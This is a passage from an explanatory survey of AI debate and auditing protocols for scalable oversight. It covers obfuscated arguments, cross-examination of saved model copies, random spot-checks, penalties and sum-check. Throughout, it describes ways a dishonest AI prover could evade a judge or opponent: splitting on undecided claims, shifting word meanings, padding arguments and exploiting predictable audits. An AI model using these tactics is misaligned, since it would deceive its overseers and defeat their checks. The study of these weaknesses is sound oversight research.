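The proof in one direction applies the 13-bit idea to the judge. Any problem in this class has a debate with a polynomial-size judge, but that judge might have to read the whole debate. To avoid this, the prover writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, the opponent points to a mistake in it, and a second judge checks only that gate. The other direction starts with a judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits and decides after each one where to look next. Across all possible runs, this judge could look in fewer than *n*ᵃ places, so the debaters can leave out the rounds it never reads, and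 a polynomial-size table of the judge's possible moves can serve as the hint.

The number of queries is proportional to log *n*, but the constant depends on the size of the judge's circuit. According to the paper, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Its bound gives 23 for a circuit of about a million gates, but 63 for a circuit of *n*³ gates. Both numbers are tiny compared with the size of the computation. No judge can go much lower, because a problem whose answer depends on every input bit requires at least log₂ *n* queries. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and may err a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3, so randomness saves very little when a capable opponent is already pointing at the error.

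These results assume that both debaters are all-powerful. The assumption hardly matters for a circuit of 1,024 gates, because an ordinary computer can evaluate the circuit and find the wrong gate. For PSPACE in general it matters as much as it did in 2018, since the judge's 13 or 63 bits are useful only if the opponent has found the right step to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound survives when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models show a similar bound. They also don't yet know how asking people questions would affect the count, which currently covers bits, not contested judgements.

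### When both sides want to choose

The protocols so far have one prover and one opponent, but in Barnes and Christiano's experiments both debaters made claims and each could object to the other's. The rules therefore had to settle which debater's choice of dispute the next round would follow. An honest debater who objects only to false claims is right in every dispute, so a dishonest debater can't win merely by choosing which dispute comes next, but it can keep the debate from ending.

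If a coin toss decides who chooses the next question, the dishonest debater can repeat the original question each time it wins, which sends the debate back to the root. In the running example, the honest debater would then need to win ten tosses in a row to reach a single step, which takes 2,046 rounds on average.

Under Barnes and Christiano's remedy, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If neither would, the debate ends and the judge rules on the current round. If only one would, that debater gives up the score and chooses. If both would, a random draw decides between them. These recursion payments discourage stalling, because a debater who keeps returning to the same question loses points each time and gets no closer to a better score.

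The penalty for choosing a step has to be small, since it also falls on the honest side. An opponent that needs ten choices to reach the false step may be penalized ten times, and it will accept this only if the total penalty is less than it gains by exposing the error. An opponent that can't locate the error has less reason to accept the penalty. In an obfuscated tree, it would lose points with each further round and probably end up at a true claim.

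### The split at which selection fails

Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic that shows where the opponent gets stuck. The prover wants to defend a false claim *F*. It picks some other statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either side can tell, and supports *F* with two subclaims:

- *A* is true;
- if *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The inference is valid, because the two subclaims together would prove *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one subclaim is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The opponent can be certain of all this and still not know which subclaim to dispute, because that depends on whether *A* is true.

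Barnes and Christiano's rules let the opponent state its position precisely. It can give *A* a probability of 50 per cent and the second subclaim a probability of zero if *A* is true, which records that the two can't both hold. But the next round follows only one subclaim, and these probabilities give no reason to choose one over the other.

Suppose the opponent disputes *A*. The prover picks another undecided statement, *B*, and supports *A* with the subclaims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if 'if *B*, then *A*' is true, then *A* is true". If *A* is false, exactly one of these subclaims is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. The prover can treat the other subclaim of *F* in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Writing them all out wouldn't help the opponent, because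 checking any one of them requires knowing about *A*, *B* or the other statements the prover picked.

The same method works in ordinary language, though less exactly. The prover looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, that would probably be true if the prover's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The prover then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer.

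Letting an opponent pick the step therefore fails at the first split where the opponent knows that one of the subclaims is false but can't tell which. Its earlier choices all kept a false claim in dispute, but now it has to guess, and no later choice can make up for a wrong guess.

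## Cross-examining copies that cannot coordinate

An opponent who knows exactly what is wrong with an argument can still lose if the prover changes the meaning of a subclaim after the opponent has chosen which one to dispute. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem after requiring debaters to split arguments into short claims, and they added cross-examination to address it.

### A word with two meanings

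Suppose a prover claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports the claim with two subclaims:

- there are three primes up to 5;
- there are two primes between 5 and 10.

The first subclaim is true, so where the error lies depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the second subclaim is also true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but the total doesn't follow because the prover has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the inference is valid but the second subclaim is false, because 7 is the only prime in the range.

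The argument fails on any single reading, but the prover can switch between readings, including 5 when the opponent disputes the second subclaim and excluding it when the opponent disputes the inference. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The opponent could ask what "between" means before choosing. This works for one word with two meanings, but an argument may contain many terms that need explaining, and the judge has limited time to read. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement that the ice's weight causes, and "weight" itself had two reasonable meanings. The judge can't penalise every ambiguous claim either, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters also make them.

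### Questioning a saved copy

Each time a debater makes a claim, raises an objection or answers a question, the protocol saves a copy of that debater. The other side can later pick one of these statements and ask the copy saved at that point a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has access only to the debate up to its own statement, so its answer can't depend on which subclaim the opponent later disputed. The questioner may repeat the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and choose which answer to quote. The judge reads only what the debaters quote.

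In the prime example, the opponent asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent therefore disputes the second subclaim, and if the prover later tries to include 5, the opponent can quote the copy's answer. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have disputed the inference instead.

The prover does no better if its copies give different answers, because the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Under the rules, the judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so compelling evidence that a debater lied or misled should decide the debate.

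The same method applies to a prover's argument that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge. The opponent asks a copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If it covers only the ice, the increase doesn't imply a spill, because water spills only if the total displacement rises. If it covers both, the opponent can dispute the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

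A copy might also refuse to commit to an answer. Dishonest debaters had often done this in the free-form debates. When asked whether uneven density in the ice would affect the water level, one debater asked what "density varying" meant and then asked another question. With cross-examination, the opponent can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the evasion. The prover then can't rely on a claim that it won't say is true or false. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples but thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

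Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different method, in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a wrong step. That method involves no saved copies.

### Why separated answers form a table

Complexity theorists had already used separation in multi-prover interactive proofs. In these, a verifier questions two or more provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questioning starts.

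A prover that sees only one question can base its answer only on that question and what it knew at the start. Its strategy therefore amounts to a table with one answer for every possible question, fixed before the verifier asks anything. A prover that remembers earlier questions can adjust each answer to fit the previous ones, so its answers need not come from a fixed table.

Suppose the 1,024 steps in the running example are updates to a ledger of a million balances. The judge can check an update by looking at a few balances but can't read a whole ledger, so the prover can only describe the ledger after step 512 in general terms. In the first round, one question about the right balance can show which half to dispute. But after another split, the judge may have seen only part of the ledger at each end of the disputed stretch. There may be exponentially many ways to fill in the balances the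 judge hasn't seen, and the prover can choose one that suits whichever half the opponent disputes.

Saved copies remove this freedom. The opponent treats the copies' most common answers as a table of about a billion entries, one for each balance after each step. It finds an update that breaks the rules and steers the debate to that step. The prover then has to state the few balances involved. Either the judge can see that they break the rules, or at least one differs from the table. In the second case, the opponent asks a copy saved at the start the same question several times and quotes the contradictory answer. If the copies pick one of two values at random, ten of them will all agree only 1 time in 512.

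Saved copies can commit a prover to a table too large to write down because, unlike the fingerprints in VerSum, they don't need a secure hash function or a written-out state. This works only if the copies are separate.

The opponent also has to know how the copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does because the two debaters are copies of each other. A reader objected that two copies given separate puzzles and rewarded for speed would each concentrate on their own puzzle, even if they could see each other's thoughts. The reply was that the debaters could share one model's internal activity as well as its parameters, but that it was uncertain whether anything like this would work.

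### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work out who would win by backtracking through every possible debate. Cross-examination avoids this limit because the prover's commitments no longer have to fit in the transcript.

For example, in a standard NEXP problem, a short program generates a logical formula with 2²⁰⁰ variables, made up of clauses of three variables each. The question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Nobody could write such a choice down, but the prover can claim that one exists and answer questions about individual variables.

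If the claim is true, an honest prover answers from a single satisfying assignment and no clause fails. If the claim is false, every table of answers violates at least one clause. The opponent names a violated clause and asks separate copies for the values of its three variables, and the judge sees that they don't satisfy it.

Barnes and colleagues therefore claim that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that multi-prover proofs have the same power, but in those proofs the verifier chooses its questions at random and doesn't need an opponent's help. In debate, an opponent must be able to find one violated clause among an enormous number, so the proof for debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

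*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that ranks oversight methods in this way, defines a method as "accessing" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time can follow a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer, even if the person cannot verify it.

A reader of the post objected that nobody can build these optimal players, because no machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If so, arguments that concern only optimal players would not show that any real system is safe. Another reader replied that trained models won't be literally optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. For example, he trusts a learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

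The same reader pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas people have fixed limits. He said he could solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is thought to be intractable, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy in theory. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which repeats the NEXP result, says that theories of alignment are generally tailored to toy scenarios to prove guarantees.

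The theorem does not establish how much cross-examination helps when the debaters have ordinary computers. It may help a lot with the ledger, because a computer can search a billion entries, which a person can't. With a formula of 2²⁰⁰ variables, neither debater could do the computation its role requires.

### A long proof and a memoryless prover

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) uses separation to check proofs that are too long for the verifier to read. The proofs come from SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. When no such values exist, a solver can prove it by resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. From "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *z*", for example, it derives "*y* or *z*". The proof, called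 a refutation, ends when the solver derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. A refutation can be exponentially longer than the formula, so a weak verifier might not even be able to download it.

The ResCertify protocol represents the refutation as three polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. One polynomial encodes the list of clauses. The other two record which pair of earlier clauses each derived clause comes from. The verifier questions an ordinary prover, which may remember the conversation, and a second prover, called the oracle, whose answers never depend on earlier questions. The paper uses a result of Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser that one such oracle is as powerful as several separated provers.

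The protocol has two parts:

- The multilinearity test checks that the oracle's answers have the right form. They must agree, at nearly every point, with polynomials in which no variable has a power higher than one. For a formula with *n* variables, this takes a number of questions proportional to *n*. The test catches an oracle that strays too far from this form at least half the time, and repetition improves the odds.
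- The zero test checks the refutation itself. The verifier turns the rules of a valid refutation into one arithmetic expression that equals zero everywhere exactly when the refutation obeys them. It picks a random point, and the prover breaks the claim "the value here is zero" into claims about smaller parts of the expression. The verifier finally asks the oracle for three values, one for each polynomial.

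A prover with a memory could cheat by giving plausible answers to each question in the first test and then whatever three values the second test required. A memoryless prover can't do this because it has to take all its answers from the same table.

The verifier's running time grows with the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the refutation, so doubling the refutation adds only constant work. The honest prover and oracle need time proportional to the length of the refutation for the zero test, and *n* times as much for the multilinearity test. An honest prover always passes. The chance that a false claim passes the zero test is at most on the order of the formula's length times *n*, divided by the size of the field. The experiments use a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, so for a formula of length 10,000 with 250 variables, this bound is about one in a trillion, up to a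 constant factor.

Czerner and colleagues tried a prototype on 2,890 formulas, of which 16 took more than an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional proof checker, and received about a thousandth as much data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver had needed to find the refutation. These figures cover only the zero test, as the prototype omits the multilinearity test and trusts the oracle's answers to have the right form. Czerner and colleagues consider that trust reasonable if, for example, the solver's code is public.

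The protocol also has to assume that the prover has no memory, because a verifier can't check whether a prover has memory or whether two provers are independent. Czerner and colleagues conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed. Such protocols can protect a user from a faulty solver, but not from an attacker who secretly links the provers.

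A developer running an AI model has an advantage over someone renting two servers, because the developer can restore a saved copy of the model and control its inputs. But ResCertify also depends on rewriting every inference as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgement.

### Copies that agree on an error

Cross-examination catches a prover giving wrong answers only if those answers change. In an obfuscated argument, every copy can give the same account of all 1,024 steps, including the false one, and the opponent still won't know which step is false.

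Barnes and colleagues give a counting example in which copies of the prover can stay consistent without planning. The debaters can count exactly over small ranges but have to estimate over large ones. To defend a total that is too high, the prover estimates the count in each half and raises both estimates equally until they add up to its total. It repeats this at each split, so the excess in each range shrinks. By the time the ranges are small enough to count, the prover's claim about the disputed range is probably correct. Copies that use the same method will produce the same numbers, and at each large split the opponent can only guess which half contains the error.

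Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of truth. Two copies of a model can reach the same false answer because they share a mistaken belief, whereas two human witnesses who were kept apart are unlikely to invent the same story.

### Coordination through the question

Copies of one model may also follow a shared convention without exchanging messages. This is harmless if the convention fixes a term's meaning in advance, which is what cross-examination is supposed to achieve. It is a problem if the wording of a question reveals which branch the debate followed. A copy asked for one balance after step 699 might guess that the opponent is disputing a nearby step and choose its answer accordingly.

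The table of answers has an entry for each wording of a question, so the prover can give different answers to two questions about the same fact. An opponent can limit this by asking its questions before it chooses a branch, or by using the same words whichever branch it takes.

Barnes and colleagues also worried about the incentives in training. A dishonest prover does best when its copies agree with one another but are unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy of the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate secretly and lose unless they make the same move. Teammates who pick at random match only a third of the time, and if they follow a rule, the other team knows it and can beat it, so the game has no equilibrium. The researchers suspected that cross-examination has none either,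 in which case training might be unstable.

The judge assumes that one debater is perfectly honest, but early in training both may lie. The judge's verdicts may then give neither a reason to lie less. A reader thought the verdicts might still discourage lying, because the debater who lies more blatantly will tend to get caught first. But this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about a minor point, since a debater caught lying will argue that the point is irrelevant.

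### Honest copies that disagree

Honest copies won't always give identical answers. If an honest prover gets one answer in a hundred wrong, an opponent who asks a question ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer to quote. An opponent who could ask once about each of the 1,024 steps would almost certainly get one. Showing the judge all ten answers would help the judge distinguish a single odd answer, which looks like a slip, from an even split, which suggests evasion.

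It was also hard to tell a contradiction from a difference in wording in the versions that Barnes and colleagues designed for human debaters, who can't be copied. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the round the question was about. The other side confirms its answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both sides have in effect committed to their answers. This requires good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep going back.

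The other version uses teams of two, with one member of each team outside the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent's answer depended on later events, the opponent's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement, along with any notes about what it meant, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and the challenger's team wins if this partner can tell which answer came from outside. The researchers had not tested this version, and readers found several problems with it:

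- A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge.
- A challenge lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, so a team might use it to pass information.
- A partner who could predict how the debate would continue could match the suspect answer without having seen it.

One reader proposed using only yes–no questions, with the challenger winning outright if the two answers differed. The same reader noted that a challenger could then ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates might well disagree. Another reader pointed out that a team could agree to say yes every time. Randomly reversing questions would prevent this, unless the team could tell which ones were reversed.

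Yes–no questions also detect less than open ones. Suppose a player in a guessing game keeps changing the secret word but has to leave it in notes for a teammate. Asking the teammate to name the word can expose the player, whereas both could answer "yes" if asked whether a word exists. With open answers, the challenger's partner can treat "dog" and "canine" as the same when the difference doesn't matter.

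Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but the original question may be ambiguous too. One suggestion in the discussion was to define any question written during a debate by how a saved copy of the questioner would explain it. The person who asked the opening question would have to clarify it, and it was unclear whether its meaning could include things that person didn't know. Another reader noted that some disputes, such as whether viruses are alive, have no right answer until someone settles on a definition. People can drop that question once they understand why it is vague, but they still have to choose when the question is which of two actions is right.

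## Auditing steps at random

An opponent who can't tell which of two subclaims is false has to guess, and separated copies of a prover can all repeat the same mistake. A random audit, also called spot-checking, doesn't require a second AI system or anyone to know where an error might be. After the prover finishes its argument, the judge checks a random sample of the steps and accepts the argument if they all pass.

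### Fixing the argument before the draw

A random audit works only if the prover fixes its argument before the steps are drawn and can't predict which ones will be chosen. Otherwise it could rewrite the chosen steps or put its errors in the others. *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a method for checking that a provider ran the language model it promised, warns of this problem for audits that check only some of the model's layers. A provider that knows which layers will be checked can tamper with the rest undetected. A prover in training may be able to exploit patterns in the judge's choices. If the judge tends to pick early steps, training will favour arguments whose errors come late.

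*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to enforce both conditions in audits of private data, such as a secret test set for AI models. The owner publishes fingerprints of all the items and registers them with several independent servers. The sample depends on a random value that a public network emits a few seconds later and that neither the owner nor the auditor controls.

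The owner could still register many versions of the same data and show only one whose sample contained no bad items. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, an owner with 10 bad items among 1,000 has a 0.35 probability of passing a 10 per cent sample, which rises to 0.88 after five hidden attempts. Their servers therefore accept only one version under an agreed name, and an owner who abandons it after an unfavourable sample fails the audit. *NanoZK* suggests computing the selection from the prover's own published record. This needs no outside source of randomness, but a prover could try many versions in private and publish one whose errors the selection misses. A language model can rewrite an argument with very little compute, so the judge has to count every attempt.

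### How many checks it takes

Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps are flawed and the judge recognises every flaw it looks at. One random check misses the flaws with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The audit therefore catches the prover with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For the running example of 1,024 steps, this gives:

| Flawed steps | Share of all steps | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
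|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3,067 |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 306 |
| 51 | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 205 | 20% | 89% | 14 |

The number of checks depends on the share of flawed steps and hardly at all on the length of the argument. If 5 per cent of the steps are flawed, 59 checks are enough for a thousand steps or a billion. If only one step is flawed, catching it takes three times as many draws as there are steps, because independent draws often repeat a step. A judge who never draws the same step twice still has to check 973 of the 1,024 steps.

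A prover that needs only one false step to reach its conclusion has no reason to include more, and it can make that step harder to find by padding the argument. If it breaks each of the 1,023 sound steps into ten smaller ones, the argument has 10,231 steps, and ten random checks find the flaw in about one audit in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano note that their method of splitting a false claim with undecided statements works to any depth, so the prover can make the chance that any particular leaf is false arbitrarily small.

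### How the shape of the tree skews the draw

A judge without a complete list of steps could pick one at random by starting at the root and flipping a coin at every split. In the balanced tree of the running example, this reaches each leaf with probability 1 in 1,024, the same as a uniform draw from the full list. The chances are equal only because that tree is balanced, and the prover decides the shape of the tree.

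Suppose the prover supports its answer with a single checkable step and the claim that the rest of the argument holds. It then splits that claim in the same way, and so on for 20 splits, which produces a lopsided tree with 21 leaves. Half of all random walks end at the first leaf, and three quarters end at one of the first two. To reach a particular leaf at the bottom, the coin has to land on the longer branch 19 times and then on the right leaf, which happens with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Drawing a leaf uniformly at random would find it 1 time in 21.

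Any audit that samples in stages has this weakness. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another method for checking a provider's work, picks a layer of the model and then samples values inside it. The chance of catching an error can't exceed the chance of picking the layer that contains it, however many values the auditor samples.

If the prover has written out the whole argument, the judge can pick a leaf uniformly at random. Otherwise, the judge needs to know how many leaves lie under each claim, so that it can choose each child with probability proportional to its number of leaves. In the lopsided tree, it follows the longer branch with probability 20/21 at the first split, 19/20 at the second, and so on. At the last split, it chooses between two leaves with probability 1/2 each. Multiplying the probabilities along the path shows that it reaches each of these two leaves with probability 1/21.

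The counts come from the prover, which would like to understate the count for the branch that contains the error. The judge can prevent this by checking three things at each split:

- the subclaims imply their parent;
- their counts are at least one and add up to the parent's;
- a claim with a count of one is a single step.

If a false claim has a stated count of *n*, the judge then exposes it with probability at least 1/*n*. If the inference or the sum is wrong, the judge sees this immediately. Otherwise, at least one child is false, with some stated count *m*. The judge follows that child with probability *m*/*n* and, once there, exposes it with probability at least 1/*m* by the same reasoning, so the overall probability is at least 1/*n*.

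This works even if the tree is too large to write out, as long as the prover states each split before the judge draws. The prover therefore gains nothing by misreporting the tree's shape, but it can still pad the argument until *n* is enormous.

### Leaves, inferences and paths

An audit has to cover the inferences as well as the leaves, because true leaves can still support a false conclusion. Karamuk and colleagues point out a similar limit for data, where checking a sample of the registered items shows how good they are but not whether the owner left something out.

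In the running example, the judge can draw evenly from all 2,047 steps and inferences or follow a path from the root to a random leaf, checking everything along it. A path takes 11 checks, covering ten inferences and one step. It always includes the root inference, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching any given step. An even draw of 11 different items has about a 1 in 186 chance of including any given item. The path is therefore more likely than the even draw to find a bad inference that covers eight or more steps, but less likely to find an error lower in the tree. A prover that knows the judge will follow paths would put its error in a single step, so an even draw is safer when the argument exists in writing.

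Checking a step can also mean redoing the work that led to it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model and later audits the training. The provider saves its full state only at intervals, so the auditor restarts from the last saved state and repeats the training up to the chosen step. If one update is corrupted, every later update can still follow correctly from the corrupted result, so a check of one later update alone would pass. A replay fails if it includes the corrupted update.

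Suppose the prover in the running example records its full results after every 64th step. A replay to any step from 641 to 704 exposes an error at step 641, but only a replay to step 704 exposes an error at step 704, and the judge has to rework 64 steps to get there. A prover that knows the intervals would put its error at step 704. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, the chance of exposing a single forged record among 200 steps depended heavily on its position. Ten draws exposed it with a probability of about 95 per cent in two cases and 5 per cent in a third, where only one possible replay crossed the forgery.

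### Checking suspicious steps more often

Checking odd-looking steps more often can help or hurt a judge, depending on whether the errors stand out. Xia and colleagues compared an even draw with one that favoured steps where the provider's records showed unusual changes. They calculated how many of 100 training steps an auditor would have to check for a 90 per cent chance of hitting one of five tampered ones. An even draw needed 37. When the provider had raised learning rates, which often left a trace in the records, the guided draw needed 12 and the audit took about half as long. When the provider had skipped updates, none of which stood out, the guided draw needed 46 and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with an even draw. The provider also writes the records, so it can smooth them on purpose. The errors in an obfuscated argument look like ordinary steps, so a judge guided by suspicion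 is likely to look in the wrong places there too.

Zhang and colleagues give a rule that lets the judge follow hunches without losing the guarantee. The judge reserves a fixed share of its checks for random draws from a complete list and uses the rest to pursue whatever the conversation suggests. The guarantee depends only on the random checks, so if they make up one fifth of the total, the guaranteed protection per check is one fifth of what fully random checking would give, even if the follow-up questions turn out to be more useful.

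### Penalties when detection is rare

A small chance of detection may still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Suppose the prover gains *G* if an error escapes and loses *L* if the judge finds it, while honesty brings neither. If the judge finds the error with probability *p*, the prover gains (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average by cheating, so deterrence requires *pL* to exceed (1 − *p*)*G*. The penalty must be more than 9 times the gain when the detection probability is 10 per cent, more than 19 times at 5 per cent, and more than 99 times at 1 per cent, which is roughly the chance that ten random checks find one false step among a thousand.

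Xia and colleagues, who derive the same condition, note that it assumes a penalty someone can enforce, a cheat who cares only about the average outcome, and a single act of cheating. Two other papers extend it:

- *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) designs a network in which strangers run AI models for one another, and a worker caught cheating loses a deposit and any unpaid earnings. It allows for audits that look at the right job but fail to recognise the cheat. If a judge recognises only half the flawed steps it sees, a 1 per cent chance of drawing one gives a 0.5 per cent chance of detection, and the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain.
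- *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the condition to written justifications from language models and includes the cost of producing them. Under its payoffs, any effort that a misleading justification saves adds to the gain from cheating.

A developer can easily enforce any penalty when training a model, but training responds to the rewards the model actually receives. At a 1 per cent detection rate, 99 of every 100 flawed arguments earn a reward. In a batch of 64 flawed arguments, the audit finds no errors 53 per cent of the time, and when that happens, the batch does not train the model to avoid flawed arguments.

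A larger penalty corrects the average reward but makes the reward noisier. With a penalty of 199 times the gain, a flawed argument loses *G* on average, but the standard deviation of its reward is about 20*G*. The average loss reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,600 flawed arguments. If the detection rate were 95 per cent, a penalty equal to the gain would produce a similar average loss, and the prover would usually be penalised for a single flawed argument. Developers also often clip or rescale extreme rewards to keep training stable, which would weaken a very large penalty.

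### When the judge raises false alarms

We have assumed so far that the judge never rejects a sound step. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, independently each time, an audit of 59 steps rejects about 45 per cent of sound arguments.

False alarms also undermine penalties. With ten checks and the same 1 per cent error rate, the judge rejects 9.6 per cent of sound arguments and 10.4 per cent of arguments with one false step. Honest and dishonest provers are then almost equally likely to be penalised. If the penalty were 99 times the gain from cheating, an honest prover would lose more than nine times that gain on average, so it might do better to give no answer. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* identifies the false-alarm rate of its audits as what engineers should work to reduce.

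One remedy is to have a second judge review every step the first judge rejects. If the two judges err independently, the audit of 59 steps then rejects only about 0.6 per cent of sound arguments. But both judges may misread the same badly worded step, and each extra review is another chance to excuse a real error.

The judge could also tolerate one failed step. In the audit of 59 steps, this raises the pass rate for sound arguments from 55 to 88 per cent, but it also raises the pass rate for arguments with 5 per cent of their steps flawed from 3 to 13 per cent. Tolerating a failure makes no sense when a single false step defeats the conclusion, because the tolerated failure may be the error.

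Xia and colleagues largely avoid false alarms by making the computation exactly repeatable, which nobody can do with human judgement. They reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit, so any difference in a replay is evidence of a problem.

### Many small checks or one large one

A judge has limited effort to divide among steps. Zhang and colleagues ask when a person with a fixed amount of effort does better with several small checks than with one check of the whole claim. In their model, the chance of carrying out a check correctly rises with effort and expertise, and falls with the amount of material to read and keep in mind. Splitting the review reduces the material in each check, but it also leaves less effort for each one and gives a true claim more chances to fail. Small checks are better only if the reduction in material outweighs both disadvantages. Greater expertise can remove the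 advantage, because an expert may be able to handle the whole claim at once.

The example is a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The review should accept a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time and a true one at least 90 per cent of the time. With 120 units of effort, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer 93.8 per cent of the time. A false claim might therefore be accepted 6.2 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent limit.

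The same effort is also enough for five randomised tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time if the person carries it out correctly. Together they accept a false claim at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a true one at least 91.1 per cent of the time, so they meet both targets. Four tests would accept too many false claims, and six would no longer be guaranteed, under the model, to accept enough true ones.

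Zhang and colleagues assumed figures for the mental load of each method. If they halve the figure for direct multiplication, that method also meets both targets. They have not tested the model on human reviewers, so the example shows that small checks can be better, but not how often.

The same targets are much harder to meet when each check covers one item on a list. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who performs 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks in a row to pass before accepting a conference schedule with 100 requirements, which is more work than checking every requirement once.

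An audit of an argument with 5 per cent flawed steps needs about 59 checks to meet the 5 per cent target. For 90 per cent of sound arguments to pass all 59 checks, the judge can wrongly fail at most about one sound step in 560. If it wrongly failed 1 per cent of sound steps, it could make only ten checks and still pass 90 per cent of sound arguments. The randomised test of a product needs far fewer repetitions because at least half of all possible tests catch a single wrong number in the table, whereas a false step in an argument can be caught only by checking that step.

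## Why a few random checks suffice in interactive proofs but not for human judgement

A random audit of 1,024 steps usually misses a single false one, because the judge can catch the error only by checking that step. Complexity theorists have found ways to rewrite a computation so that one error changes almost everything a judge might check. The judge can then verify an enormous computation by asking one prover a few random questions, even if there is no opponent and nobody knows where the error is. But this rewriting requires a formula for every step, and nobody has one for human judgement.

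### How one error spreads

The rewriting uses polynomials over a finite field. For example, the numbers 0 to 100 form a field of 101 elements if we replace the result of every calculation with its remainder after division by 101. The usual rules of arithmetic hold in this field.

Suppose the correct polynomial is *x*² + 3*x* + 5 and the prover states 2*x*² − 8*x* + 33. Their difference is (*x* − 4)(*x* − 7), so they agree only at 4 and 7. Any two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, because their difference has degree at most 2. A judge who compares them at a point chosen at random from 101 possibilities exposes the false one with probability at least 99/101, or about 98 per cent.

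If one entry in a list of 101 separate facts is wrong, a random check finds the error 1 time in 101. But a prover can't make a polynomial of degree 2 wrong at only one of 101 points, because changing one value forces at least 98 others to change.

### Adding up the errors in 1,024 steps

The sum-check protocol uses this property round by round. In the running example, the steps can be numbered from 0 to 1,023 as ten-digit binary numbers. The function *e* takes these ten digits and equals 1 if the step is wrong and 0 if it is right. The prover claims that the values of *e* add up to 0. If only step 700 is wrong, the true total is 1. Counting from zero, step 700 is number 699, which is 1010111011 in binary.

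The judge first extends *e* so that it accepts any ten numbers in the field, not only zeros and ones. If the only error is at step 700, the simplest extension is a product of ten factors, one for each binary digit of 700. Each factor has its own variable *x*, and equals *x* if the digit is 1 and 1 − *x* if it is 0. The product is 1 at step 700, 0 at every other step, and non-zero at most of the points that aren't steps.

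The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a straight line whose value at 0 should be the number of errors in the first half of the argument and whose value at 1 should be the number in the second half. The true line is *x*, with values 0 and 1. A prover that claims there are no errors has to send a line whose two values add up to 0, such as one that is 0 everywhere.
2. In a debate, an opponent would now choose a half. The judge instead draws a random number, say 57, and asks about the line's value there, which blends the two halves. The prover's line gives 0 and the true line gives 57.
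3. The prover defends its value with a second line, which divides the blend in two again. The true line is now 57(1 − *x*). If the judge draws 20, the true value is 57 × (−19), or 28 in this arithmetic, and the prover is still claiming 0.
4. After ten rounds, the prover has committed itself to one value of *e* at ten random numbers. The judge works out that value and compares.

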